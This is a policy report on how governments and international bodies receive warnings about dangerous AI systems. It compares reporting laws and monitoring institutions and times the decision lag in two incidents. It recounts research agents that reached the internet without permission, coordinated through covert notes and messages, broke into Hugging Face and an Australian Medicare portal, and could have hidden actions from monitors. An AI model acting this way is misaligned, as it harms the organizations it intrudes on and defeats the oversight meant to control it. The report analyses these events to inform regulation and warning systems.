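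The AI Office was still analysing the companies' replies to the August requests when it sent more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November, asking how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing.

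Her account is the best available evidence on how well the European channel works, and it is mixed. The regulator receives reports, but three months after its powers began it had to ask for the number of incidents, so it can't yet tell whether they are becoming more common.

The AI Office also has limited means of checking what it receives. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* puts the number working on AI safety at 40. The Commission has hired outside specialists, including METR, to help it spot models evading human oversight (The Irish Times (2026)), and is building secure test environments. In the spring, the law was in place but the Commission had no model to test. According to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, OpenAI had offered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but four or five meetings with Anthropic had produced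 no access to Mythos. Since August, the Commission has been able to insist on access.

Whether the EU will use its strongest powers depends partly on politics. Soares reports that when the EU announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and threatened severe consequences. An order to withdraw a leading American model would probably provoke a stronger reaction.

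### Models that have not been released

Many of the most worrying models are still inside the companies, and how far the Act covers them is disputed. Some legal experts think it covers only models already on the market. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that it may also cover models that are never released. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official said that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that they will apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

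On that reading, a developer who finds during testing that a model is trying to escape has no duty to tell EU regulators until the model succeeds or the company prepares to sell it. The official's position avoids regulating every experiment, but it leaves regulators much less time to respond. Requiring developers to report only the dangerous capabilities they find in testing would recover some of that time without regulating the tests themselves.

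### Three American states

US states have gone further than Congress in requiring reports. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

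California's definition is narrow in some places and broad in others. It counts theft of a model's weights or loss of control only if death or injury results, whereas in the EU a theft alone starts the five-day reporting period. But California also counts some warning signs before anyone is hurt. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls is covered if it does so outside a test designed to provoke this and the behaviour shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

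SB 53 also covers models that a company uses only in-house. Large developers, with annual revenue above $500 million, must regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law doesn't give the emergency office power to halt a model, but the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The state may also pass incident reports to the federal government.

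New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the deadline to 72 hours. It also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois has a third law, SB 315. A developer with customers in all these places may have to describe the same event to several authorities, using different definitions and deadlines. A single form that satisfies them all would be simpler, but the overlap helps because one office may take seriously a report that another overlooks.

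### Federal testing and the White House Accord

The main federal technical body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department centre that tests models by agreement with their developers. Its staff reportedly keep a White House office informed. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) describes CAISI as underfunded and understaffed. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, had a budget of $10 million in 2024, while Amazon put $4 billion into Anthropic in a single investment.

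Voluntary testing can produce a warning before release, which an incident report usually can't. But a company has less reason to take part the more it has to hide. Even when a test finds a problem, CAISI has to persuade the developer, or someone else in government, to act.

The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 does little to help warnings reach the government. Trump and six technology companies agreed on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. An auditor may well find problems that the company's own staff have missed or played down. But the company hires the auditor, and a voluntary accord can't force the company to report these problems to the government.

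Some warnings bypass the agencies. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a private Senate briefing with researchers including Geoffrey Hinton and Max Tegmark, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. Nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak. Senators can hear criticism that companies would leave out, but outside researchers mostly know about incidents that are already public.

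### Britain's access without powers

The UK's AI Security Institute has no statutory power to demand a model, a document or an incident report. Yet The Decoder reported that in May 2026 the institute was the only government body in Europe that had tested Mythos directly, while the European Commission was still holding meetings about the model.

Companies have reasons to cooperate with such a body. It offers expert testing that they often can't easily do themselves, and it can't fine them for what it finds. Its results can also quickly lead to a public warning, as when the National Cyber Security Centre responded to the Zero Energy tests.

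But the institute can't stop a release, and it depends on developers continuing to see a benefit in cooperating. A company under commercial pressure could give it less time, a weaker version of the model or no access at all, just when a warning mattered most. Britain could reduce this risk by giving the institute a right of access and leaving enforcement to a separate regulator, so that the institute's testers still couldn't impose fines.

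### Proposals to fill the gaps

*Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto et al., 2024), written for the Federation of American Scientists, proposes that Congress create a national AI incident reporting hub. Companies, researchers and members of the public would report to it voluntarily and confidentially. Existing public databases draw mainly on press coverage, so they probably contain a small fraction of incidents.

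The hub would accept reports of harms and of hazards, such as dangerous capabilities that nobody has misused yet. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) likewise includes events that could have caused harm. The forms would have few required fields, and people could reveal their identity only to the hub's staff. As a reward, contributors who let the hub share a redacted version of their reports might see other companies' reports earlier or in more detail.

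Croxton and colleagues would place the hub at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, because it sets standards and doesn't punish anyone. Their model is aviation, where NASA, as a neutral third party, runs a confidential reporting system for the regulator. The hub's staff could follow up on credible threats and inform other agencies. Croxton and colleagues estimate the cost at $10 million to $25 million a year, little compared with what companies spend on a single large training run.

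Gailmard and colleagues draw on similar reporting systems in medicine and transport, but would require developers to report a short list of severe events and let them report lesser ones voluntarily. They argue that American agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration already have the power to recall unsafe products, including some that use AI, and mainly lack information about where the risks are. Better reporting might be enough to make that power useful for those products. It would help less with a model still in a company's laboratory, because the system would collect reports of events that occur after release.

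The former CISA head wants a faster process for the most serious signals. Technical leaders from the AI companies would meet weekly with senior intelligence and security officials in an AI risks council. They would examine incidents, near misses and new capabilities, including those of foreign and open-weight models, and ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation was. A classified assessment would set out the evidence for and against each scenario, what remained unknown and what to do. It would go to one White House official, who could order more tests, convene an emergency response or take the matter to the president.

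The proposal needs no new agency or law, and it names a person who has to decide, which is an improvement on reports that end up in a database. But without a law the companies could choose what to bring to the council, and the question could lead to false alarms. If the council has a 2 percent chance each week of wrongly recommending an emergency response, the chance of at least one such mistake in a year is 1 − 0.98⁵², or about 65 percent. After a few of these mistakes, the official may stop reacting. The council should therefore be much more willing to recommend another test than an emergency response.

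### How the channels compare

| Channel | Models used only in-house | Near misses | What the recipient can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU incident report | Disputed; the official would wait until a model gets out and affects the market | Only with a connected serious incident | Demand answers, test, fine, restrict or recall |
| EU panel alert | Legally unsettled | Yes, if they suggest a concrete risk | The same, if the Commission chooses |
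| California's SB 53 | Yes, through risk summaries | Some cases of deception | Seek fines, inform other authorities |
| CAISI and the UK institute | If the developer agrees | If the developer agrees | Advise and warn |
| Croxton and colleagues' hub | If someone reports them | Yes | Follow up and inform other agencies |
| Weekly council | If companies bring them | Yes | Order tests, start an emergency response |

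The bodies with the most authority tend to receive warnings last. The EU can take a model off the market, but it requires a report only after a serious incident. The bodies that might hear about a near miss mostly have to ask someone else to act. Mehta's clearinghouse is one attempt to connect the two. A simpler step would be to extend existing reporting duties to near misses and dangerous test results. The Commission's science and ethics advisers moved in this direction on 16 November 2026, when the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence* called for incident reporting and learning from near misses.

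### Lawsuits, secrets and too many reports

Companies fear that a report will be used against them in court. The Commission says that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal doubts that this will hold in practice. Even if it does, a report can still reveal facts that a victim's lawyer could use.

A simple calculation shows when fines outweigh this fear. Suppose an incident will cost the company R in lawsuits and lost business if it becomes known, and that concealment adds a fine F if investigators discover it, which they do with probability q. Reporting costs R, while hiding costs q·(R + F) on average. The company is better off reporting when

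q·F > (1 − q)·R.

If a company with a turnover of 20 billion would lose 50 million once a problem became known, whether it reported the problem or was found out, its decision to report could depend on the fine for concealment. The EU's maximum fine for that company is 600 million, so reporting is cheaper on average when the chance of discovery is above about 8 percent. With California's maximum of 1 million, the chance would have to be above 98 percent. Companies may report for reasons other than money, but a fine that small does little to help an employee argue for disclosure. Anonymous channels for insiders and protection against retaliation therefore matter more in California, because they raise the chance of discovery.

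Croxton and colleagues would reduce R instead, by keeping reports confidential and sending them to a body that doesn't punish. This should bring in more reports of near misses, as long as companies trust the arrangement. The approach is less suitable for severe incidents, where the authorities may need to order a company to act and victims have a claim to know what happened. Gailmard and colleagues' division between compulsory and voluntary reports fits this difference.

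Developers have legitimate secrets, and a detailed report on how an agent escaped could help someone repeat the escape. Journalists have asked how the Commission would protect a dangerous model if it gained access to one. The usual response is to restrict who sees the information, and members of the EU panel sign confidentiality declarations. But secrecy also keeps the warning from other companies with the same weakness and makes it hard to notice when officials have ignored a report. The Commission learned of some incidents from the press, so it should be wary of rules that would prevent such reporting. A reasonable compromise is to send redacted warnings to other developers immediately and publish an account once the weakness has been fixed.

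The objection about volume applies mainly to systems open to everyone. Gailmard and colleagues warn that broad or vague rules can overwhelm a regulator with poor reports. For example, a hub might receive 10,000 reports a year, of which 10 point to a severe danger. If its first screening caught 90 percent of those and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the rest, staff would have about 509 flagged reports, of which 9 pointed to a severe danger. Staff could handle that number if they had time for a second review, but not if every flag triggered an emergency response.

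Compulsory reports from a few large developers should be easier to handle. The EU's code even lets a company group similar incidents, provided it meets the deadline for the earliest one. Forty safety staff could still struggle if agents began causing hundreds of incidents a month, but in November 2026 Virkkunen complained that she had too little information.

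## Monitoring across borders

The European Commission can order OpenAI and Anthropic to answer its questions, but no international body outside the European Union has that power. Most of these other bodies compile what companies, governments, researchers and journalists choose to make public, so they usually learn of a danger after someone else has seen it. National institutes can observe more because they test models themselves, but they often need the developer's cooperation.

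### A yearly report by experts

The International AI Safety Report is the best-known of these compilations. More than 30 people write it, and its secretariat is based at the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila. Outside specialists read the early drafts. A panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organizations then comments on the full text, as do senior advisers, companies and civil society groups. The panel gives only technical feedback, and the writers decide what to include.

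Governments don't have to approve the report, which makes it more independent but also means that no government has accepted its findings. Bengio and colleagues list China, but not the United States, among the countries represented on the 2026 panel. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that reviewed the draft. They could correct mistakes about their own models, but nobody could make them reveal test results the writers didn't know about.

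Planning for the second edition began in February 2025, a year before it came out. If the evidence cutoff for every edition falls about two months before publication, as it did for the first, a finding that just misses the cutoff waits about 14 months to appear, and the average finding waits about eight. AI capabilities can change a lot in that time. Bengio and colleagues report that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks of about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier, so anyone still relying on the older figure would have underestimated the length of these tasks by a factor of three.

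To shorten the wait, the team published two interim updates in the autumn of 2025, one on capabilities and one on safeguards. An update every four months, with the same two-month lag, would cut the average wait to four months. That is still too slow to help against an escaped agent, but fast enough for governments to learn that a trend has steepened or that a standard test no longer works.

A yearly synthesis therefore works poorly as an early warning. It is more useful for preparing officials to interpret warnings, because those who already understand how AI could help an attacker need less time to make sense of a new test result.

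The safety report declines to recommend policy, but a warning can be useful without a recommendation. The Pacific Tsunami Warning Center, for example, tells governments how high the waves may be and when they may arrive, but doesn't order evacuations. The safety report has no comparable scale for AI risks. It could rate each risk and state how far the rating had changed since the last edition, and still leave the response to governments.

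### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years. Under the founding resolution, they are to produce an annual summary report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The first was timed for a UN conference on AI governance in Geneva in July 2026.

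The panel's independence depends on how its members are chosen. Candidates applied through an open call, the Secretary-General proposed a list, and the General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 over American objections. This gave countries with no large AI company a say in who would assess the technology, which may make them more willing to believe the results. But most of the evidence on frontier models is in the United States, and the panel has no right to demand it.

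Its remit is also broader than the safety report's, covering AI's opportunities and social effects in general. Bengio and colleagues dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm from their second edition, partly to avoid duplicating such work. But the remit is narrower in that the resolution excludes military uses of AI.

If the two bodies agree about a danger, policymakers shouldn't count that as two independent warnings. Both work mainly from published research, so a test that misleads one will probably mislead the other.

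### Press reports and voluntary returns

The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, updates its AI incidents monitor more often. The monitor uses software to scan news articles from around the world and sort them into incidents and hazards. This is cheap and quick and needs no government's permission, but it can detect only what journalists have reported.

Counts based on news coverage can rise while the number of incidents falls. Suppose there are 1,000 incidents in one year and the press covers 5 percent of them, so the monitor records 50. If there are only 750 incidents the next year but the press covers 10 percent, the monitor records 75, an increase of half in a year when incidents fell by a quarter. The monitor is better for finding types of harm that officials hadn't thought of than for measuring whether harm is increasing.

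The OECD also runs the reporting framework for the Hiroshima process, a set of voluntary commitments for AI developers that the G7 countries agreed in 2023. Since February 2025, companies have been able to fill in a common questionnaire on how they identify risks, test models and handle incidents. The OECD publishes the answers but doesn't audit them. Readers can compare companies' stated practices and see when a company changes its answers from one year to the next. But the questionnaire mostly covers procedures, so a company could describe its testing accurately and still leave out a recent alarming result.

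### The national institutes

Ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU, launched a network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. The network, which does not include China, is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

Several of these institutes have run joint tests on the same models, partly to find out why their results differ. This work helps early warning because an internationally agreed threshold is of little use if tests in London and Singapore give different results for the same model. Members could also use the network to warn each other quickly.

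The network of ten institutes has no inspectors of its own. An institute that gets early access to a model by agreement may have to keep what it learns confidential, and a developer that distrusts one member may share less with all of them. The network also provides less coverage than it appears to if only two or three of the institutes can access unreleased models.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

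None of these arrangements gives the American and Chinese governments a direct way to warn each other. In September 2026, after a summit in Washington, they agreed to create one.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange "by November", and a communication channel for "SI incidents". China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November", and a channel for "AI incidents". The White House also said the two leaders had agreed to use the term SI, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), but the Chinese text doesn't use it.

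Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the two names probably cover the same thing. Still, someone reading only the American text could think the channel is for extremely advanced systems. The omissions in both texts are a bigger problem. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House gave no starting date and that it remains unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each side would share.

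VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports different expert views on which incidents the channel would cover. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests it could cover an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects it to require serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The channel might have been used often in 2026 under Triolo's definition but hardly at all under Chan's.

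Triolo adds that both governments would first need domestic rules that make companies report serious incidents. The United States has no such federal rule, and California's law doesn't require the state to share the reports it receives with the federal government. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company, their developer might not notice for days, as happened with Hugging Face. The Chinese government would probably find out first, and the American official who took its call might have no information to share.

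The line would then carry more questions than warnings. It could still help prevent an accident from turning into a conflict. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche asks how either government would assure the other that such an intrusion was not a deliberate attack. A phone call alone wouldn't do it, since a government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident. The odds that it really was an accident change as follows:

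odds after the message = odds before × P(message | accident) / P(message | attack).

If both kinds of government would send the same message, the fraction is 1 and the call doesn't change the odds. Suppose instead that the caller supplies the agent's logs. If an innocent government could always do so, and a guilty one could forge convincing logs one time in ten, the fraction is 10 and even odds of innocence become 10 to 1. A warning sent before the victim has noticed anything is also more credible than a denial afterwards, because a deliberate attacker would rarely reveal its own attack. The channel therefore needs technical staff who can exchange evidence quickly, as well as diplomats.

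### Whether the November exchange took place

It is hard to tell from the two governments' accounts how many times they have met. China's commerce ministry said the first AI dialogue took place in September, during trade talks in the United States (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). But when a reporter asked on 8 October when the new mechanism would first meet, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman referred the question to the responsible department (华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*).

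On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would be more useful for early warning than a hotline, since it could help both governments recognise a dangerous model before it caused an incident.

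Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). No written statement released after the talks included this (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). In the Chinese account, Xi called more generally for communication to guard against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

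The officials' dialogue was apparently a separate event. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed it for the 27th, under the trade talks that Bessent leads with Vice Premier He Lifeng. It is unclear whether it took place. If the leaders' conversation counts as the promised exchange, the two governments kept to their timetable, but there is no sign that they agreed on what counts as an incident or who answers the line.

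Competition limits how much further the United States and China can go. Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips through data centres abroad. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that September's modest results might be close to the most the relationship would allow, but he thought talking could build some confidence.

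### Three models for a stronger monitor

In 2023 several people in the AI industry proposed new institutions modelled on those in other fields. Mustafa Suleyman and Eric Schmidt wanted an expert body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. OpenAI's leaders suggested that the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for superintelligence. Suleyman and the political scientist Ian Bremmer proposed a body like the Financial Stability Board, which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators.

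| Model | Data it would need | Consent it would need | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate panel | Published research, plus results that companies volunteer | Governments join and approve the main findings | Too slow, and dependent on evidence that companies may withhold |
| Nuclear inspectorate | Chip inventories, records of large training runs, entry to data centres | A treaty that admits inspectors | Models are much easier to copy and hide than uranium |
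| Financial Stability Board | Confidential reports held by national regulators | A political agreement, without a treaty | It sees only what those regulators can obtain |

The IPCC does no research of its own, and its assessments take five to seven years. It can work this way because satellites and weather stations produce much of the evidence in public. Governments approve its summaries line by line, which slows the process and can weaken the wording, but makes it awkward for them to deny the findings later. For AI, the safety report and the UN panel already supply most of what this model offers, and do so faster. Adding line-by-line approval would gain political commitment but reduce the lead time for warnings.

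The IAEA is the only one of the three that could carry out its own inspections. But during the 1980s its inspectors checked the sites Iraq had declared and missed the government's secret weapons programme, which they uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. AI inspectors would face a harder task. They could count the chips in a large data centre, which is difficult to hide, but would need far more intrusive access to learn what the chips were doing. A developer can also run copies of a trained model elsewhere on much less hardware.

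Inspections can provide a warning even when they fail. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in December 2002, nearly four years before its first nuclear test. If the United States and China had agreed to admit inspectors to their largest data centres, a sudden refusal by one could warn the other side. Neither country is close to agreeing to this. Chan called any kind of arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

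The Financial Stability Board looks like the most realistic model. The G20 set it up in 2009, its decisions have no legal force, and both the United States and China belong to it. Twice a year, it and the International Monetary Fund run an early warning exercise that briefs finance ministers in confidence on unlikely but severe risks. An AI equivalent could do the same with incident reports and test results. If three regulators each received two reports of agents escaping in the same way, each might dismiss them as a coincidence, but someone who saw all six probably wouldn't.

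Financial regulators can share such information across borders because their own laws let them demand it from banks. The EU's AI Office could do the same for AI, but the US government would have only what companies had agreed to share.

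## How long it takes from a warning to a decision

Even a monitor with access to every company's data would shorten only part of the decision lag, the time between the first available sign of a danger and a response taking effect. The lag has five stages. Somebody has to notice that something is wrong (detection), work out who or what caused it (attribution) and tell the people who can act (notification). Those people then have to choose a response (decision) and carry it out (implementation). OpenAI's agents broke into other organizations' systems in two incidents in 2026, and the records of both incidents are detailed enough to time most of these stages.

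### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first signs to May. On 12 May an agent in training left a note asking other agents for a file, and on 26 May an agent reached the internet without permission. An internal team saw both kinds of behaviour in late May. In early July the agents' activity knocked out an internal system, but the leaders who handled the outage didn't know that agents were using the system to exchange messages. Staff rebuilt it and restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents were back on the internet.

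The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected it, reported it to law enforcement and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. An alert went off at OpenAI on 19 July. The company traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly on 21 July.

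Hugging Face had detected the attack but couldn't attribute it, and OpenAI, which could attribute it within a day, hadn't detected it. A clearinghouse like the one Mehta proposes might have saved a few days by asking every developer on 16 July to check its logs.

OpenAI attributed the attack nine days after it started and 55 days after the first unauthorized internet access. The 55-day figure is the fairer measure of decision lag, which starts with the first available sign. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". That is easier to see in hindsight, because the investigators already knew which odd events in the logs had led to an attack.

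### The training pauses

OpenAI began stopping the test runs on 19 July. Immediately after the incident, it also paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for runs that could execute code or reach the internet. OpenAI disclosed a larger step on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It was also keeping its largest planned training run on hold while it checked its safeguards in smaller runs.

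OpenAI announced the pause 29 days after it attributed the attack, but it probably decided sooner. The post describes the two-week pause in the past tense, so if it was already over, OpenAI must have made the decision by about 4 August. The attack alone may not explain the pause, because OpenAI also cited early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities.

Putting the new safeguards in place took longer. On 18 August, many research workloads were still waiting to move to more secure environments. OpenAI's new monitoring system is supposed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An hour would be a large improvement on July, although it doesn't count activity that the monitors miss. The monitoring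 uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the models it monitors.

Anthropic disclosed in late July that its Claude models had compromised three organizations during misconfigured tests. It later paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks and was the second of the leading companies to reveal a training pause (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

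OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, so it began around 20 September.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. The public learned on 23 October that training had been running again for three weeks. By then METR and Redwood Research, another research group, had found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*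 (2026).

### The Medicare portal

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs much of what happened next, using emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November.

- **12 August:** By this date OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident, after looking back through billions of agent runs.
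- **10 September:** OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for security tip-offs from the public.
- **11 September:** Staff found the email in a daily sweep of the inbox, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- **15 September:** The agency confirmed that the portal had a weakness.
- **19 September:** The news reached the Prime Minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute, nine days after the email.
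- **23 September:** Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach.
- **6 October:** An OpenAI executive apologized at a parliamentary hearing, which Lexie White covers in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*.
- **10 November:** The government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review.

In Australian time, 83 days passed between the break-in and the email. Albanese dated the break-in to 18 June, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026), which makes the gap 84 days. The one-day difference comes from time zones. He said the disclosure took "way too long", as Kobie (2026) reported in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*.

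The table compares the stages in the two cases, starting from each break-in. OpenAI made the decision in the Hugging Face column, and the Australian government made the one in the Medicare column.

| Stage | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 8 days for OpenAI | Up to 54 days |
| Attribution | 1 day | No separate delay, since OpenAI was reviewing its own agents |
| Notification | 1 day | At least 29 days to the agency, then 9 to the Prime Minister's office |
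| Decision | At most 28 days, when OpenAI announced the pause | 52 days |
| Implementation | Incomplete on 18 August | Bill planned for 2027 |

If OpenAI had written to Australia on the day it recorded the incident, the government would have heard at least 29 days sooner. A legal deadline for reporting could remove much of that delay, but it wouldn't have shortened the weeks before OpenAI noticed the break-in. Better monitoring would have shortened those weeks, saving more time than faster reporting.

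The government also lost time. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said attackers used to take about two and a half years to exploit a newly detected weakness but now take about 10 hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. If he is right, an attacker who knew of the flaw could have used it before anyone at Services Australia opened the email. An agreed contact for urgent reports would be an easy remedy. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the formal notice, so the two sides were already in high-level contact.

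On mandatory reporting, the November decision strictly commits the Australian government only to consider the idea. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes the third recommendation, which the government accepted, as saying that it should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". However, the government plans to include reporting duties and a new regulator in a bill in 2027, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*.

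### Five years for a law

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021 and gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models in August 2026, more than five years later. The proposal came 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT and had no rules for such models, so legislators had to add them while negotiating the Act. Developers' duties under these rules began in August 2025, but the Act delayed enforcement by a year.

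METR's time horizon grew roughly 200-fold from GPT-4 (March 2023) to Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). Even the low end of the interval for Opus 4.6 is more than 80 times GPT-4's figure.

But once the powers existed, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within four weeks. A government that starts writing a law after an incident can't act that quickly. This is a good argument for passing general powers early, even if legislators can't yet foresee what regulators will need them for.

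### Famine and pandemic warnings

Governments can receive a warning in good time and still not act on it. From August 2010, the Famine Early Warning Systems Network, which the US government funds, warned of drought and hunger in the Horn of Africa. The United Nations declared a famine in southern Somalia about eleven months later, on 20 July 2011, and aid increased sharply only after that. About 258,000 people died in the crisis, and a common estimate is that half of them died before the declaration.

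The threshold for declaring a famine was part of the problem. On the international scale, an area is in famine only when at least a fifth of households face an extreme lack of food, more than 30 percent of children are acutely malnourished, and at least two people in every 10,000 die each day. Donors who waited for the declaration therefore acted only after many people had died. The armed group al-Shabaab also delayed aid by keeping many agencies out of the area. When drought returned in 2017, donors responded earlier and Somalia avoided a famine. The memory of 2011 probably helped, though agencies could also reach more people by then.

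The World Health Organization (WHO) declared COVID-19 an international emergency on 30 January 2020, a week after its advisers split over whether to do so. At that point it knew of about 7,800 confirmed cases, only 98 of them outside China. Taiwan and South Korea moved quickly to find and isolate cases, and the United States restricted travel from China within days. But many governments did little to expand testing or buy equipment in February, which an independent panel later called a lost month. By 11 March, when the WHO first used the word "pandemic", confirmed cases had risen about fifteenfold. Britain ordered a lockdown on 23 March, 53 days after the emergency declaration.

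In both cases governments had the warning and spent most of the delay deciding what to do. They already knew the standard responses to famine and infectious disease, an advantage they would lack with AI. If an AI company reported tomorrow that a model had copied itself onto outside servers, most governments would first have to work out what they could do.

There is less evidence that warning systems work than their popularity suggests. In 2026 the evidence centre of the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity, published a systematic review of warning systems for extreme weather and climate events. Gavin White (2026) writes in *Do early warning systems work?* that the reviewers started with about 25,000 studies and included 111. White, who works for a partnership that promotes early action, says that nobody in his field really questions the assumption that better warnings save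 lives. His own answer to the title's question is "It depends". Many of the excluded studies may have been irrelevant, but 111 is still a small number for a field with decades of storms and floods to study, and AI warnings have almost no such record.

### Whether visible incidents shorten the lag

OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" for itself and the world. The attack seems to have sped up detection of other incidents. It led OpenAI to review its models' past activity, and by late October the company had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. OpenAI recorded the Medicare break-in after a review of this kind, so without the Hugging Face attack, the Australian government might never have heard about the break-in.

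The effect on governments is less clear. Australia accepted the review's recommendations 48 days after Albanese announced the breach, which is very fast. But the breach made an existing effort more urgent, since parliament had set up its AI committee in August, before anyone in Canberra knew about the Medicare portal breach. On 12 October the committee cited the breach when it recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies and giving security agencies early access to new models, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

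In the United States, lawmakers called for new measures in August, and a proposed AI Kill Switch Act was under discussion, according to a page from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. In September, however, the White House settled for a voluntary accord, two weeks after Trump dismissed the fear of catastrophe as a hoax. The European Commission used binding powers, but they came from a law that predated the attack. Britain's cyber security agency responded to the Zero Energy test results around the start of December with advice. Over these months, the incidents mostly sped up decisions that someone already planned or had the power to make.

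Policymakers have good reasons to let incidents guide them. Incidents show which dangers are real and where the defences failed, and they can change minds that a test score wouldn't. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament in October that they would welcome a duty to report such break-ins. Incidents may even spare governments from understanding the technology in detail. Thinkable Review's *Why We Must Tackle AI through Laws, not Bureaucratic Regulations* argues that politicians only need to make the right people liable for the damage, because company bosses who risk ruin will then find the technical fix themselves, or slow down if there is none.

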